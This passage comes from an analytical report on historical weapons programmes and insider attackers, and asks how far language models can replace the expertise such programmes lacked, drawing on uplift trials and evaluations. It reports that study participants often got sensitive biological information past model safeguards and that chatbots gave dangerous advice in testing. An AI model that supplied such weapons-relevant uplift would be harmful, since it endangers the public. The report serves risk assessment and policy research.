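The Soviet programme was short of uranium and plutonium for most of those four years, and knowing the design sooner could not bring the test forward unless the plutonium was ready. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Problems with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year. In 1945 a Soviet team searching Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building an earlier, experimental reactor. The find may therefore have been worth about as much to the programme as Fuchs's information.

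The Soviet Union gained from its spies because it already had physicists who could use the intelligence they sent. Holloway thinks those physicists could have built the bomb without it, but more slowly.

### Why they volunteered

Fuchs offered his services to the Soviets in 1942, according to The National Archives, so Moscow did not have to find him or tempt him with a salary. In his confession of January 1950, he said that at first he meant only to tell them that work on a bomb was going on. They asked for details, and he began with his own research. He thought the worst thing he had done was to explain the principle of the plutonium bomb. Later, at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, he began to withhold some information, and in early 1949 he stopped passing any.

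Hall similarly wrote, in a statement published in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, that he had been worried about an American monopoly of the bomb and had imagined only "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent". Wellerstein is a little sceptical of this explanation, which Hall gave in his seventies, and suspects that Hall's ego as a clever 19-year-old had much to do with it.

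Other scientists on the project shared Hall's worry and did not become spies. The Nation points out that Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share information with the Soviets openly, and that Joseph Rotblat resigned. Hall's opinions alone would therefore not have singled him out. He passed his security check even though his Soviet sympathies were obvious, according to the Kirkus review of *Bombshell*.

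### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Investigators spent seven years and more than 600,000 working hours on the case. By summer 2008 prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself that July, before they could charge him.

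The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the government's case against Ivins. Genetic tests had linked the letters to a flask of anthrax that he had created and kept, and he was one of the country's leading experts on the bacterium. In September 2001 he spent more than 31 hours in the secure laboratory on evenings and weekends, compared with less than nine in total from January to July, and he could not explain why. The vaccine programme he had spent his career on was in trouble, and the attacks revived it. His e-mails also showed serious psychological problems. Investigators said they had ruled out everyone else with access to the flask.

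If this is right, Ivins is an almost pure example of an insider who acts alone. But no jury ever heard the evidence, and apart from the genetic link most of it was circumstantial. The investigators had also earlier suspected the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same laboratory and had access to the same strain. Their interest in him became public in 2002, and they later cleared him because he had never been able to enter the rooms where the flask was kept.

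At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the anthrax coming from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The committee did not examine the rest of the police evidence and took no view on anyone's guilt.

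It also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker had needed. The Department of Justice had argued that very few Americans had the skill to make the material and that some of Ivins's colleagues lacked it. Without a sound estimate, the letters cannot establish that only a leading expert could have sent them. Ivins must have been the sender for the letters to show what an expert with access could do alone.

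### The nurse in the Rajneeshee commune

Ivins, if he was guilty, needed nobody's help, but the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru with a large commune in Oregon, relied on Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who ran the commune's medical services. In 1984 the commune's leaders hoped to win a county election by making other voters too ill to take part. Puja helped them contaminate restaurant salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. It was apparently a trial for election day, but the leaders never carried out the larger attack.

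Health officials at first blamed the restaurants' staff. The truth came out a year later, after Rajneesh fell out with his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and accused her in public. She and Puja both went to prison.

Like Aum's scientists, Puja was a believer whom the leaders already had at hand. She was not an insider, because she worked in a commune's clinic rather than a sensitive laboratory. Her training was fairly ordinary, but the task was also fairly simple, because the leaders wanted to make people sick rather than kill them in large numbers.

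### How common malicious insiders are

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many insiders spied. Historians know of four wartime spies among the several thousand staff at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whom Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified only in 2019. That is roughly one in a thousand or fewer, but it counts only the spies who were discovered. Wellerstein notes that the laboratory's own security staff caught none of them. Even after Fuchs came under suspicion, investigators found no evidence of his spying, and the court convicted him solely on his confession.

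The full scale of Soviet espionage took many years to emerge, according to History of Government's *What's the context* (2020). In 1951 the official American list of proven spies inside the wartime atomic project included Fuchs, Greenglass and the British physicist Alan Nunn May, but not Hall or Seborer. The FBI questioned Hall that year but never charged him, according to the Nuclear Museum, and he became widely known as a spy only in the 1990s. Historians still argue about whether a supposed further spy at Los Alamos, code-named Perseus, was a real person, a mistranslation or a hoax.

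There is even less evidence about laboratory scientists who carry out attacks. If the anthrax letters count as one such attack in a given period, and attacks happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of attacks per period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The FBI's figures do not narrow this range, because investigators chose the 1,040 people they looked into for their access or skills, or after tips from the public. One culprit among them would not give the rate among scientists in general. With so little data, any estimate of malicious intent among biology PhDs has to rest largely on judgement. Insiders who plan an attack and then abandon it usually leave no record.

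### What could stop an insider

Fuchs and Ivins could have gained little from AI, so a chatbot's refusal to answer would hardly have slowed them. Fuchs was passing on his own work and his colleagues', Ivins had more than twenty years' experience with anthrax, and a model could not have added to the access either man had. Safeguards would also be hard to aim at such people, because an anthrax researcher has good reasons to ask about anthrax, and a model that refused him would have to refuse his honest colleagues too.

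One exception is a junior employee who has access to dangerous material but does not know what to do with it, since AI might supply part of the missing skill. Another is the recipient of leaked documents, who might use a model to make sense of them. This would make the leak more valuable but no easier to carry out.

Vetting and laboratory security deal with access, so they have a better chance of stopping an insider. But vetting did not stop Hall, and Ivins still had his job when he died, even though a psychiatrist had reportedly once called him homicidal. Part of the difficulty is that spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate check flags mostly innocent people. If a laboratory had 5,000 staff, including three spies, a check that caught two of the spies and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag about 250 innocent people. If the laboratory dismissed everyone flagged, it would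 lose about a twentieth of its staff and still employ one spy.

A laboratory can protect its most dangerous material without judging anyone's character by letting fewer people near it, keeping track of it, and requiring a second person to be present. Entry records also gave investigators an important part of their case against Ivins. After the letters, Congress required FBI background checks for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. No similar attack from inside an American laboratory has come to light since, but such attacks were so rare before 2001 that this is only weak evidence that the checks work.

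None of these measures would have stopped Puja. Clinics do not vet nurses the way weapons laboratories vet physicists, and salmonella is too common for governments to restrict as they do anthrax. Safeguards on AI might not have stopped her either, because her own training was enough to do what the commune's leaders wanted.

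## What an expert supplies, and how much of it a language model can replace

Puja needed no expert because her task was simple, and Ivins, if he was guilty, was an expert himself. Most of the other programmes wanted experts but found poor ones, found them late or found none. Whether a language model could have helped them depends on which part of an expert's work they lacked. For instance, a chatbot might have explained parts of the drawings that Khan brought to Pakistan, but it could not have supplied his contacts in European industry.

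The table lists eight things that experts have done for weapons programmes, with a case for each and a rough judgement of what language models can do as of October 2026.

| What the expert supplies | A case where it mattered | Can a language model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Fuchs told the Soviets about a problem with plutonium | Published facts, mostly yes; secrets, no |
| Choice of approach | Pakistan gave up a simpler centrifuge for Khan's harder one | Partly, if the user describes his staff and equipment accurately |
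| Diagnosis of failures | Iran lost centrifuges to a small assembly mistake | Often on paper, less reliably in the laboratory |
| Skilled hands | Iraq wanted Schaab to come and set up a machine himself | No, and robots can do only simple steps |
| Teaching others | Zippe repeated his centrifuge work in Virginia | It explains well, but may leave little skill behind |
| Judging other people's work | Balseiro's commission exposed Richter | Sometimes, if the leader asks and gives it honest evidence |
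| Contacts | Khan's suppliers knew him and wanted more orders | Hardly; it has no standing with anyone |
| Legitimate cover | Danilenko had a civilian reason to be in Iran | No |

### Facts and choices

Published facts are the easiest part of an expert's contribution to replace. Search engines had already made most of them accessible, so early sceptics argued that chatbots added little. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, disagrees. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably not finding them.

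A model may also raise points that the user would not have thought of. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for dangerous answers, told *The New York Times* that it "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). AI companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman had the training to recognise which answers were sound, so his experience is weak evidence of how a novice would have judged them.

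Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, applied this idea to past failures when there was hardly any experimental evidence. He noted a theory that Endo had misunderstood something basic about botulinum toxin, and found in June 2023 that ChatGPT readily explained the point. He also suggested that an AI laboratory assistant might have helped Endo with anthrax, and that a chatbot might have taught al-Qaeda's Rauf Ahmad, a specialist in food microbiology, about agents he did not know. These are arguments about what might have happened, and Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative and accepted that Aum had failed for other reasons too.

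His suggestion is more convincing for Ahmad than for Endo. Ahmad was working outside his own field, and al-Zawahiri kept him apart from Sufaat, so he had few people to ask. Endo had colleagues he could have asked, and the cult ignored the warning signs it had. A chatbot might have been more useful to those colleagues, who took Endo's word that he had made a harmless anthrax strain deadly and could have asked it whether the claim was plausible.

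Choosing an approach takes more than facts, because the best choice depends on what a particular staff can do with the equipment it has. A chatbot has only the user's description of the staff and equipment, which may be wrong. Endo would presumably have described himself as a competent bacteriologist, so a chatbot might have recommended work beyond his ability.

### Diagnosis on paper

Some advice, such as the correction Iran's centrifuge engineers needed, is short enough to write down, and language models now do well on written tests of such advice. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on parts of the test, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Chan and colleagues report 43.8% for the best model in the original study, and the newspaper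 reports 55% to 61% for the latest models. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

The format partly explains the experts' low average. To get a question right, they had to identify every true statement in a list of four to ten, within 15 to 30 minutes and without asking a colleague. A virologist who misses one statement out of eight gets no credit, though her advice might still have rescued the experiment. The models beat the experts at this exercise, but the experts' score does not mean they can diagnose only one failure in five. Other tests give different results. The GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's 2026 safety report for that model, includes a test on laboratory protocols in which another recent OpenAI model scored below the expert baseline.

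*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this ability. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked on longer computer-based problems either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

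The effect is large, and the interval is well above 1. But only ten people took the written tests, some participants had tested language models before, and everyone knew which condition they were in. All the work was done on a computer, where a wrong answer didn't waste materials or weeks of work. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals probably did not lower the results much.

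### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far that included laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

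The participants had five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

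The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people who had language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). That is an uplift of −1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The models seem to have helped people grow cells. Of the people with access to models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with access to models also finished the task about six days sooner.

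So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the results are consistent with anything from moderate harm to considerable help. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. It does fit their finding that, for 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, a larger share of people with models than without reached the stage.

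Before the results came out, biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without would complete the core tasks. In both groups, far fewer people did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently regarded laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

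### Wrong advice as well as missing skill

The idea that the models supplied facts but the novices lacked the tacit knowledge to use them does not fit the details of the trial very well. Biologists traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, who shows them how to keep a culture sterile and what healthy cells look like, so the researchers had expected this task to be difficult. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it.

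Assembling DNA went much worse, and the models often got the explicit knowledge wrong, giving people incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the chat transcripts, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

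This makes the result less reassuring than it first appears. Developers can reduce factual errors in ordinary ways, by training models on better data or connecting them to software that checks sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that already make fewer such errors. Better models would have made less difference if poor manual technique had caused most of the failures. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

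The conditions were also much easier than anything a weapons programme would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory, materials and legal permission, and split the process into separate tasks, and nobody had to work in secret. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board, but the Forum had no authority over the design. An independent statistician carried out the random assignment.

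### The developers' own trials

AI companies also run their own trials, which mostly test planning rather than laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift among novices and contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic said in 2025 that even the highest-scoring plan in one novice trial contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

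More recent tests have involved trained biologists. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a small trial in which people with doctorates in biology wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The company did not consider even the best plan fully viable.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in January 2024 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. The Anthropic result is a better guide to current models because GPT-4 is far behind them.

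Scores like these are hard to convert into a probability of success. A marker gives partial credit for each correct step, but one critical mistake may make the whole plan fail. A team with a laboratory can find the mistake and try again, though, as Iran's engineers did with their centrifuges. The developers' trials stop before that stage, so they show that models help people write better plans, but not how many more of those plans would work after a year of corrections.

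### Perón's problem with a chatbot

Perón funded Richter for years because he could not tell whether Richter's claims about fusion were true. A novice with a chatbot has much the same problem, because its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Joe Torres, a leader of the Boston trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

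Novices are not good at telling the two apart. On the virology test, people with models scored 28%, although the best model of that generation scored about 44% alone. They must often have failed to get the right answer from the model, or rejected it. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The participants with models seem to have noticed the problem, since they came to think the models less helpful between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, people without models became more convinced that they were missing something.

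An expert can spot errors that a novice would accept. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls a nuclear weapons specialist who asked ChatGPT about his own career. It quoted his testimony to Congress, which he knew was invented because he had never testified. That was an early version of ChatGPT. Newer models invent less, but this also makes users less likely to check their answers.

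Perón eventually got a second opinion from a commission. A novice can get one from a second model for much less money. But participants in the computer-based study had several models to compare and still often did worse than a model working alone. Models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes.

A novice who cannot judge advice can sometimes still judge the result of following it. In the Boston trial, participants could send their DNA for sequencing and learn within a day whether it was right. Aum's chemists could also run a quick test, but Endo had nothing comparable for his bacteria. Bad advice does the most damage where the user has no quick and reliable test of the outcome, so it is probably a bigger problem in biological weapons work than in chemical work.

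A model might be more useful for checking a human expert, though no trial has tested this use. Perón could have used one to learn that nobody had achieved controlled fusion, and which measurements would prove that Richter had. But he already had capable physicists he could have consulted, and his unwillingness to ask them was a bigger problem than any lack of advisers.

### Hands, teaching and cover

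Robots are the obvious way for a language model to do physical laboratory work, but so far they can do only small parts of it. *BioAgent* (2026) reports 50 attempts at each of a series of simple actions with culture plates, pipettes and tubes. Its own system succeeded every time at many of these actions, but it succeeded in 94% of attempts to take a plate out of an incubator and 84% of attempts to tighten a cap. Three rival systems mostly succeeded in between a third and four-fifths of attempts.

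Small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If nobody intervenes, a robot that performs each step correctly 94% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 29% of the time. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes another laboratory robot system, lists problems that controlled tests leave out, such as contamination, materials that vary and equipment that drifts out of adjustment. It says a substantial gap remains between its results and a system that scientists would trust with a real experiment.

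Sandbrink expected AI assistants to make some kinds of tacit knowledge easier to get, including small adjustments that could be written down but haven't been, and knowledge spread across several fields. They would do little for muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. The Boston trial gives this some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video of someone doing the work may convey things that a written answer cannot.

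When a human expert teaches well, the staff keep the skill after he leaves. Studies of ordinary education give little reason to expect as much from a chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews several trials, one of which gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a short lesson in Esperanto followed by about 20 minutes of practice. Students who could use ChatGPT during practice attempted fewer questions and did no better than the other students in an exam taken without it. A weapons programme could keep using the chatbot for years, so it would matter less if the staff forgot the facts, but they would still have to learn the manual skills themselves.

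A language model might make it easier to learn from experts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice tutors respond to students' mistakes using written guidelines. A language model produced some of these guidelines to capture what expert tutors know but seldom state. If this works widely, some tacit knowledge will be written down. But tutoring suits a language model because the skill consists largely of what the tutor says. The method also needs experts to learn from, which a programme looking for its first expert doesn't have.

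Contacts and cover depend on who a person is. Khan's suppliers dealt with him because they had done business together for years. Danilenko's work on industrial diamonds gave him a civilian reason to lecture on explosions in Iran, whatever else he taught there. A chatbot can identify companies or scientists working in a field, but it cannot vouch for a stranger. Sandbrink mentions that people might use language models to manipulate scientists into helping them, but does not develop the idea. Better technical advice would not have removed Endo's fear of being traced when he ordered bacteria.

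### Ouagrham-Gormley on organisation

Ouagrham-Gormley would consider this list incomplete. She argues that a programme's success depends less on whether it has experts than on how it organises its work, keeps its teams together and handles secrecy. Her evidence comes largely from interviews that she and a colleague conducted with former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, technicians and managers.

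She told Hear This Idea that even excellent civilian scientists needed years to learn weapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new laboratory called Vector with leading virologists, who spent about five years learning even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

Her main example is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had orders to produce an anthrax weapon that another institute had designed. The factory received some 400 pages of documents and a sample, but tried for two years and failed. Even after the designers came to work alongside the staff, it took another three years to adapt the process to the local equipment, conditions and skills, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. This is stronger evidence of what documents leave out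 than the first Soviet atomic bomb, because the factory and the institute belonged to the same programme and the designers were trying to help.

She distinguishes what one person knows from what a team knows jointly. When a team splits up, each member keeps their own part, but the joint knowledge tends to disappear. This led her to doubt the Western grants that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in their old institutes, a policy she had at first thought sensible. Where the important knowledge belonged to the team, the grants could also preserve the team's ability to make weapons if Russia ever wanted it again.

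Secrecy makes all this harder. Managers divide the staff into groups that may not talk to each other, so a person with a problem does not know who could solve it. They also promote people they trust. At one point a dentist loyal to the head of South Africa's programme ran one of its facilities, and Iraq replaced competent people with loyal ones.

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies the same reasoning to AI. A model's instructions, however detailed, are still written information that somebody has to adapt to a particular laboratory. Novices cannot recognise the errors in them, and experts, who can use them better, must still test them. She also objects that studies of AI concentrate on the first stage, the design of an agent, and neglect the later stages and the difficulty of combining all the stages. She does not claim that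 AI could never help, and said in the interview that a technology that made living agents behave more predictably would worry her.

### How far the old cases still apply

Her interviewer pointed out that the programmes she discusses date from the twentieth century. Since then, manufacturers have built much laboratory skill, such as copying DNA, into kits and machines. She replied that new tools create new problems, which only someone with experience can recognise. That is probably true of unfamiliar work. But one of her examples of tacit knowledge was seeing that cells look "happy", and she doubted that a machine could ever learn to do it. In the later Boston trial, 42 of the 76 people who had neither a teacher nor a chatbot kept cells healthy enough to pass. They worked with a standard type of cell in a good laboratory, so the result does not carry over to weapons work, but it does suggest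 that novices can learn some skills of this kind faster than her account implies.

The interviewer also worried that her cases might reflect bad managers more than any inherent difficulty. Cults and dictatorships choose leaders for loyalty, and the next group might have a good organiser. A language model could also advise on organisation. It can draw up a schedule, point out that two parts of a plan do not fit together, or recommend testing a product before building a factory for it.

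How much that would help depends on why the earlier programmes were badly run. Aum had good advice. Takizawa told Murai that the truck would catch fire, and Nakagawa's tests on mice gave the leaders a reason to stop. Libya's government kept reorganising its nuclear programme for reasons that had little to do with not knowing how to manage it. Leaders who overrule their own staff would presumably overrule a chatbot too. A competent leader with little experience would gain more, but the historical record contains few such leaders.

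AI might also make secrecy less damaging to a programme's organisation. Sandbrink argued that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret had limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and that AI would help covert programmes in particular if it let a few people do large-scale scientific work. Someone who can ask a model questions from five fields does not have to recruit five specialists in secret or persuade them to talk to each other. This challenges Ouagrham-Gormley's theory more seriously than any improvement in written instructions, because it would remove the need for much of the organisation she describes. For now, this applies mainly to reading, calculation and planning. People still have to do the laboratory work, and a programme on the scale of Stepnogorsk would still need a large staff.

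## Who gains more from AI: actors who can hire experts or those who cannot

A chatbot that explains and plans well but cannot do laboratory work helps some actors more than others. Aum's anthrax team, Libya's nuclear programme and a man working alone in his kitchen all lacked know-how, but for different reasons, and a chatbot would address only some of those reasons.

### Four positions an actor can be in

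Some actors cannot afford to hire an expert. Others have the money but cannot find an expert, trust one, or employ one without being detected. A third group has scientists who trained in the wrong subject, and the rest have the experts they need.

| Position | Cases | What a language model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot pay an expert | Most lone actors | Cheap advice, but no laboratory or materials |
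| Can pay but cannot recruit | Aum's sarin factory, Libya, al-Qaeda before 1999 | Advice without the risk of approaching anyone |
| Has the wrong scientists | Endo at Aum, Ahmad and Sufaat at al-Qaeda | Help for a trained person in an unfamiliar field |
| Has the right people | The Soviet bomb project, Pakistan under Khan, Tsuchiya, Ivins if he was guilty | Mostly a saving of time |

An actor's position depends on the task. Aum was in three of the four positions at once. Tsuchiya could make sarin in a laboratory, but Endo could not make a biological weapon, and the cult failed to recruit the Russian engineers it wanted for its factory. Iraq had experienced advisers for its centrifuges but none for the weapon itself.

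Wealth did not guarantee access to experts. Aum could pay for a sarin factory and Libya for Khan's centrifuges, but neither could buy the staff it needed. Perón funded Richter, whose claim to have achieved controlled fusion was false. Some experts helped for reasons other than money. Fuchs volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union, and the chemist Tsuchiya joined Aum for religious reasons. Money worked best for governments like Iraq's. A rich group that operates in secret may have almost as little access to experts as a poor one.

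It is hard to find a well-documented case of an actor that lacked only the money to hire a specialist. Poor actors may give up or fail too early to leave much of a record. Most actors historians can study had money, so past cases are better evidence about failed recruitment than about poverty.

### Skill and the wish to kill

The main argument that AI mostly helps people who cannot hire experts is that few people could make a chemical or biological weapon, few want to kill strangers in large numbers, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. Karnofsky (2024) used this argument in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* to propose a "tripwire", a capability that should oblige a developer to have strong precautions in place before going further. A model would cross this tripwire if it could advise someone without deep expertise as well as a human expert could, giving that person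 a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%. At the $5,000 a month that Iranian representatives reportedly offered former Soviet scientists in the 1990s, $50,000 would have paid one specialist for ten months, with nothing left for equipment. The person's bigger problem would be finding a specialist who was willing to help and would not go to the police.

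The tripwire rests on the assumption that a human expert could guide a novice through the work remotely. Karnofsky thinks this might be possible with pictures, video and dedicated attention, but suggests testing it on a harmless task, with a human expert playing the part of the AI and advising novices by instant message. If the novices fail, a model that merely matches the expert should not get them much further. The Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk gives some reason to doubt that remote guidance is enough, since its trained staff needed the designers to come and work beside them.

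Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the ability and the motive to kill many people may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill on that scale usually lacks the skill and discipline to do so. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation, which has protected everyone else, by giving the loner the skill of a trained virologist. He counts Ivins, Aum and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs for nearly twenty years, as rare exceptions.

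The argument depends little on whether Amodei is right about the psychology of virologists, because it holds even if skill and motive are unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 has the skill and that skilled people are half as likely as others to want to use it. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number of people with both skill and motive would rise about 20,000-fold. If skill and motive were unrelated, it would still rise 10,000-fold, so the scarcity of skill accounts for nearly all of the increase.

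Amodei's reasoning does not apply to states. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most of them presumably saw it as a career. They supplied the skill to carry out their leaders' aims. Aum worked in much the same way on a smaller scale, with Tsuchiya providing the chemistry for Asahara's plans. An organisation can already combine one person's intentions with another's abilities, which is what Amodei fears AI will do for a loner.

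Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that few violent people may choose to use a model even if it could help them. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and might take months of patient work. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he thinks the danger becomes serious over several years and across millions of people, since only one person needs the motive. He also points out that ideological terrorists, such as the September 2001 hijackers, have patiently prepared attacks over long periods.

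*How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar ranking for different reasons. It attributes most of the risk to terrorism, because many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were easy to get. It treats states as less of a worry because they seem unlikely to use a catastrophic weapon on purpose, and it attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised releases. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that a state that gains a great deal from AI may still never use the weapon, a possibility that arguments about know-how tend to miss.

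As evidence that models are close to supplying the skill an attacker lacks, Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly cites assessments that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. But the Boston laboratory trial found no clear uplift from models of about the same period. The claim that skill and malice rarely coincide is therefore much better supported than the claim that a model can now supply the skill.

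### States and organised groups

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at a British think tank, argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that AI companies and their advisers are preoccupied with a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They say this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They also object that companies test their models mainly on pandemic viruses. Making a nerve agent takes different skills, so a model's virology score is a poor guide to how much it would help someone make one.

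Hersman and Nelson's complaint is partly fair. Most laboratory evidence on AI concerns novices, who are cheaper to recruit for a trial than experienced scientists. Amodei's essay discusses states mainly in connection with drones, surveillance and propaganda. But Karnofsky had proposed a separate tripwire for states in 2024, more than a year before Hersman and Nelson wrote. A model would cross that tripwire if it could help several moderately resourced state programmes perform at least as well as a well-funded team of top experts could in 2023.

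Hersman and Nelson say more about neglect than about why a state would need a chatbot. Karnofsky's reason is that working with AI could be easier and less risky than recruiting top scientists for a secret project.

History gives this some support, since Israel could frighten Egypt's rocket engineers and inspectors could question Danilenko. A government that runs a model on its own computers avoids both risks, as well as the risk that an expert takes a bribe or goes home after five years. But it needs its own copy of the model. A state that used an American company's chatbot would leave a record of its questions with a foreign firm, which may be riskier than inviting an expert like Danilenko to lecture on industrial diamonds.

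A state is also more likely to have the other things a weapon needs. In the invented example near the start of this report, the actor with premises and funds but no expert gained the most from a model. Aum and al-Qaeda were roughly in that position, as are governments with a weak scientific base. Someone like Rauf Ahmad, a microbiologist working outside his own field, may be especially well placed to use a model.

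In one tabletop study, teams of general biologists using Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, reportedly outperformed teams of specialists. If this result held up in a laboratory, it would matter most to actors whose scientists were trained in the wrong field. But a tabletop study tests only planning, and Endo had other problems besides planning.

Some states would gain less than this suggests, because their scientists can move into a new field without help. Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. By most accounts they produced a credible design in about three years. An AI model might have shortened that time, but it could not have made the uranium or plutonium.

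NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, examined the records of 44 states and found that 23 had or probably had a biological weapons programme at some point. Most of these had given it up by the time they joined the treaty banning such weapons. NTI concludes that controls on materials or knowledge are unlikely to stop a state, given how much money many states have, and that working on their incentives makes more sense. These findings support Hersman and Nelson's view of who might want AI's help, but they also suggest that many of those states could manage without it.

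### If expertise is not the main obstacle

Perhaps AI helps hardly anyone, rich or poor, because a lack of expertise seldom stops them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on organisation is the most detailed version of this argument. Al Mauroni, an American defence analyst, makes a blunter version.

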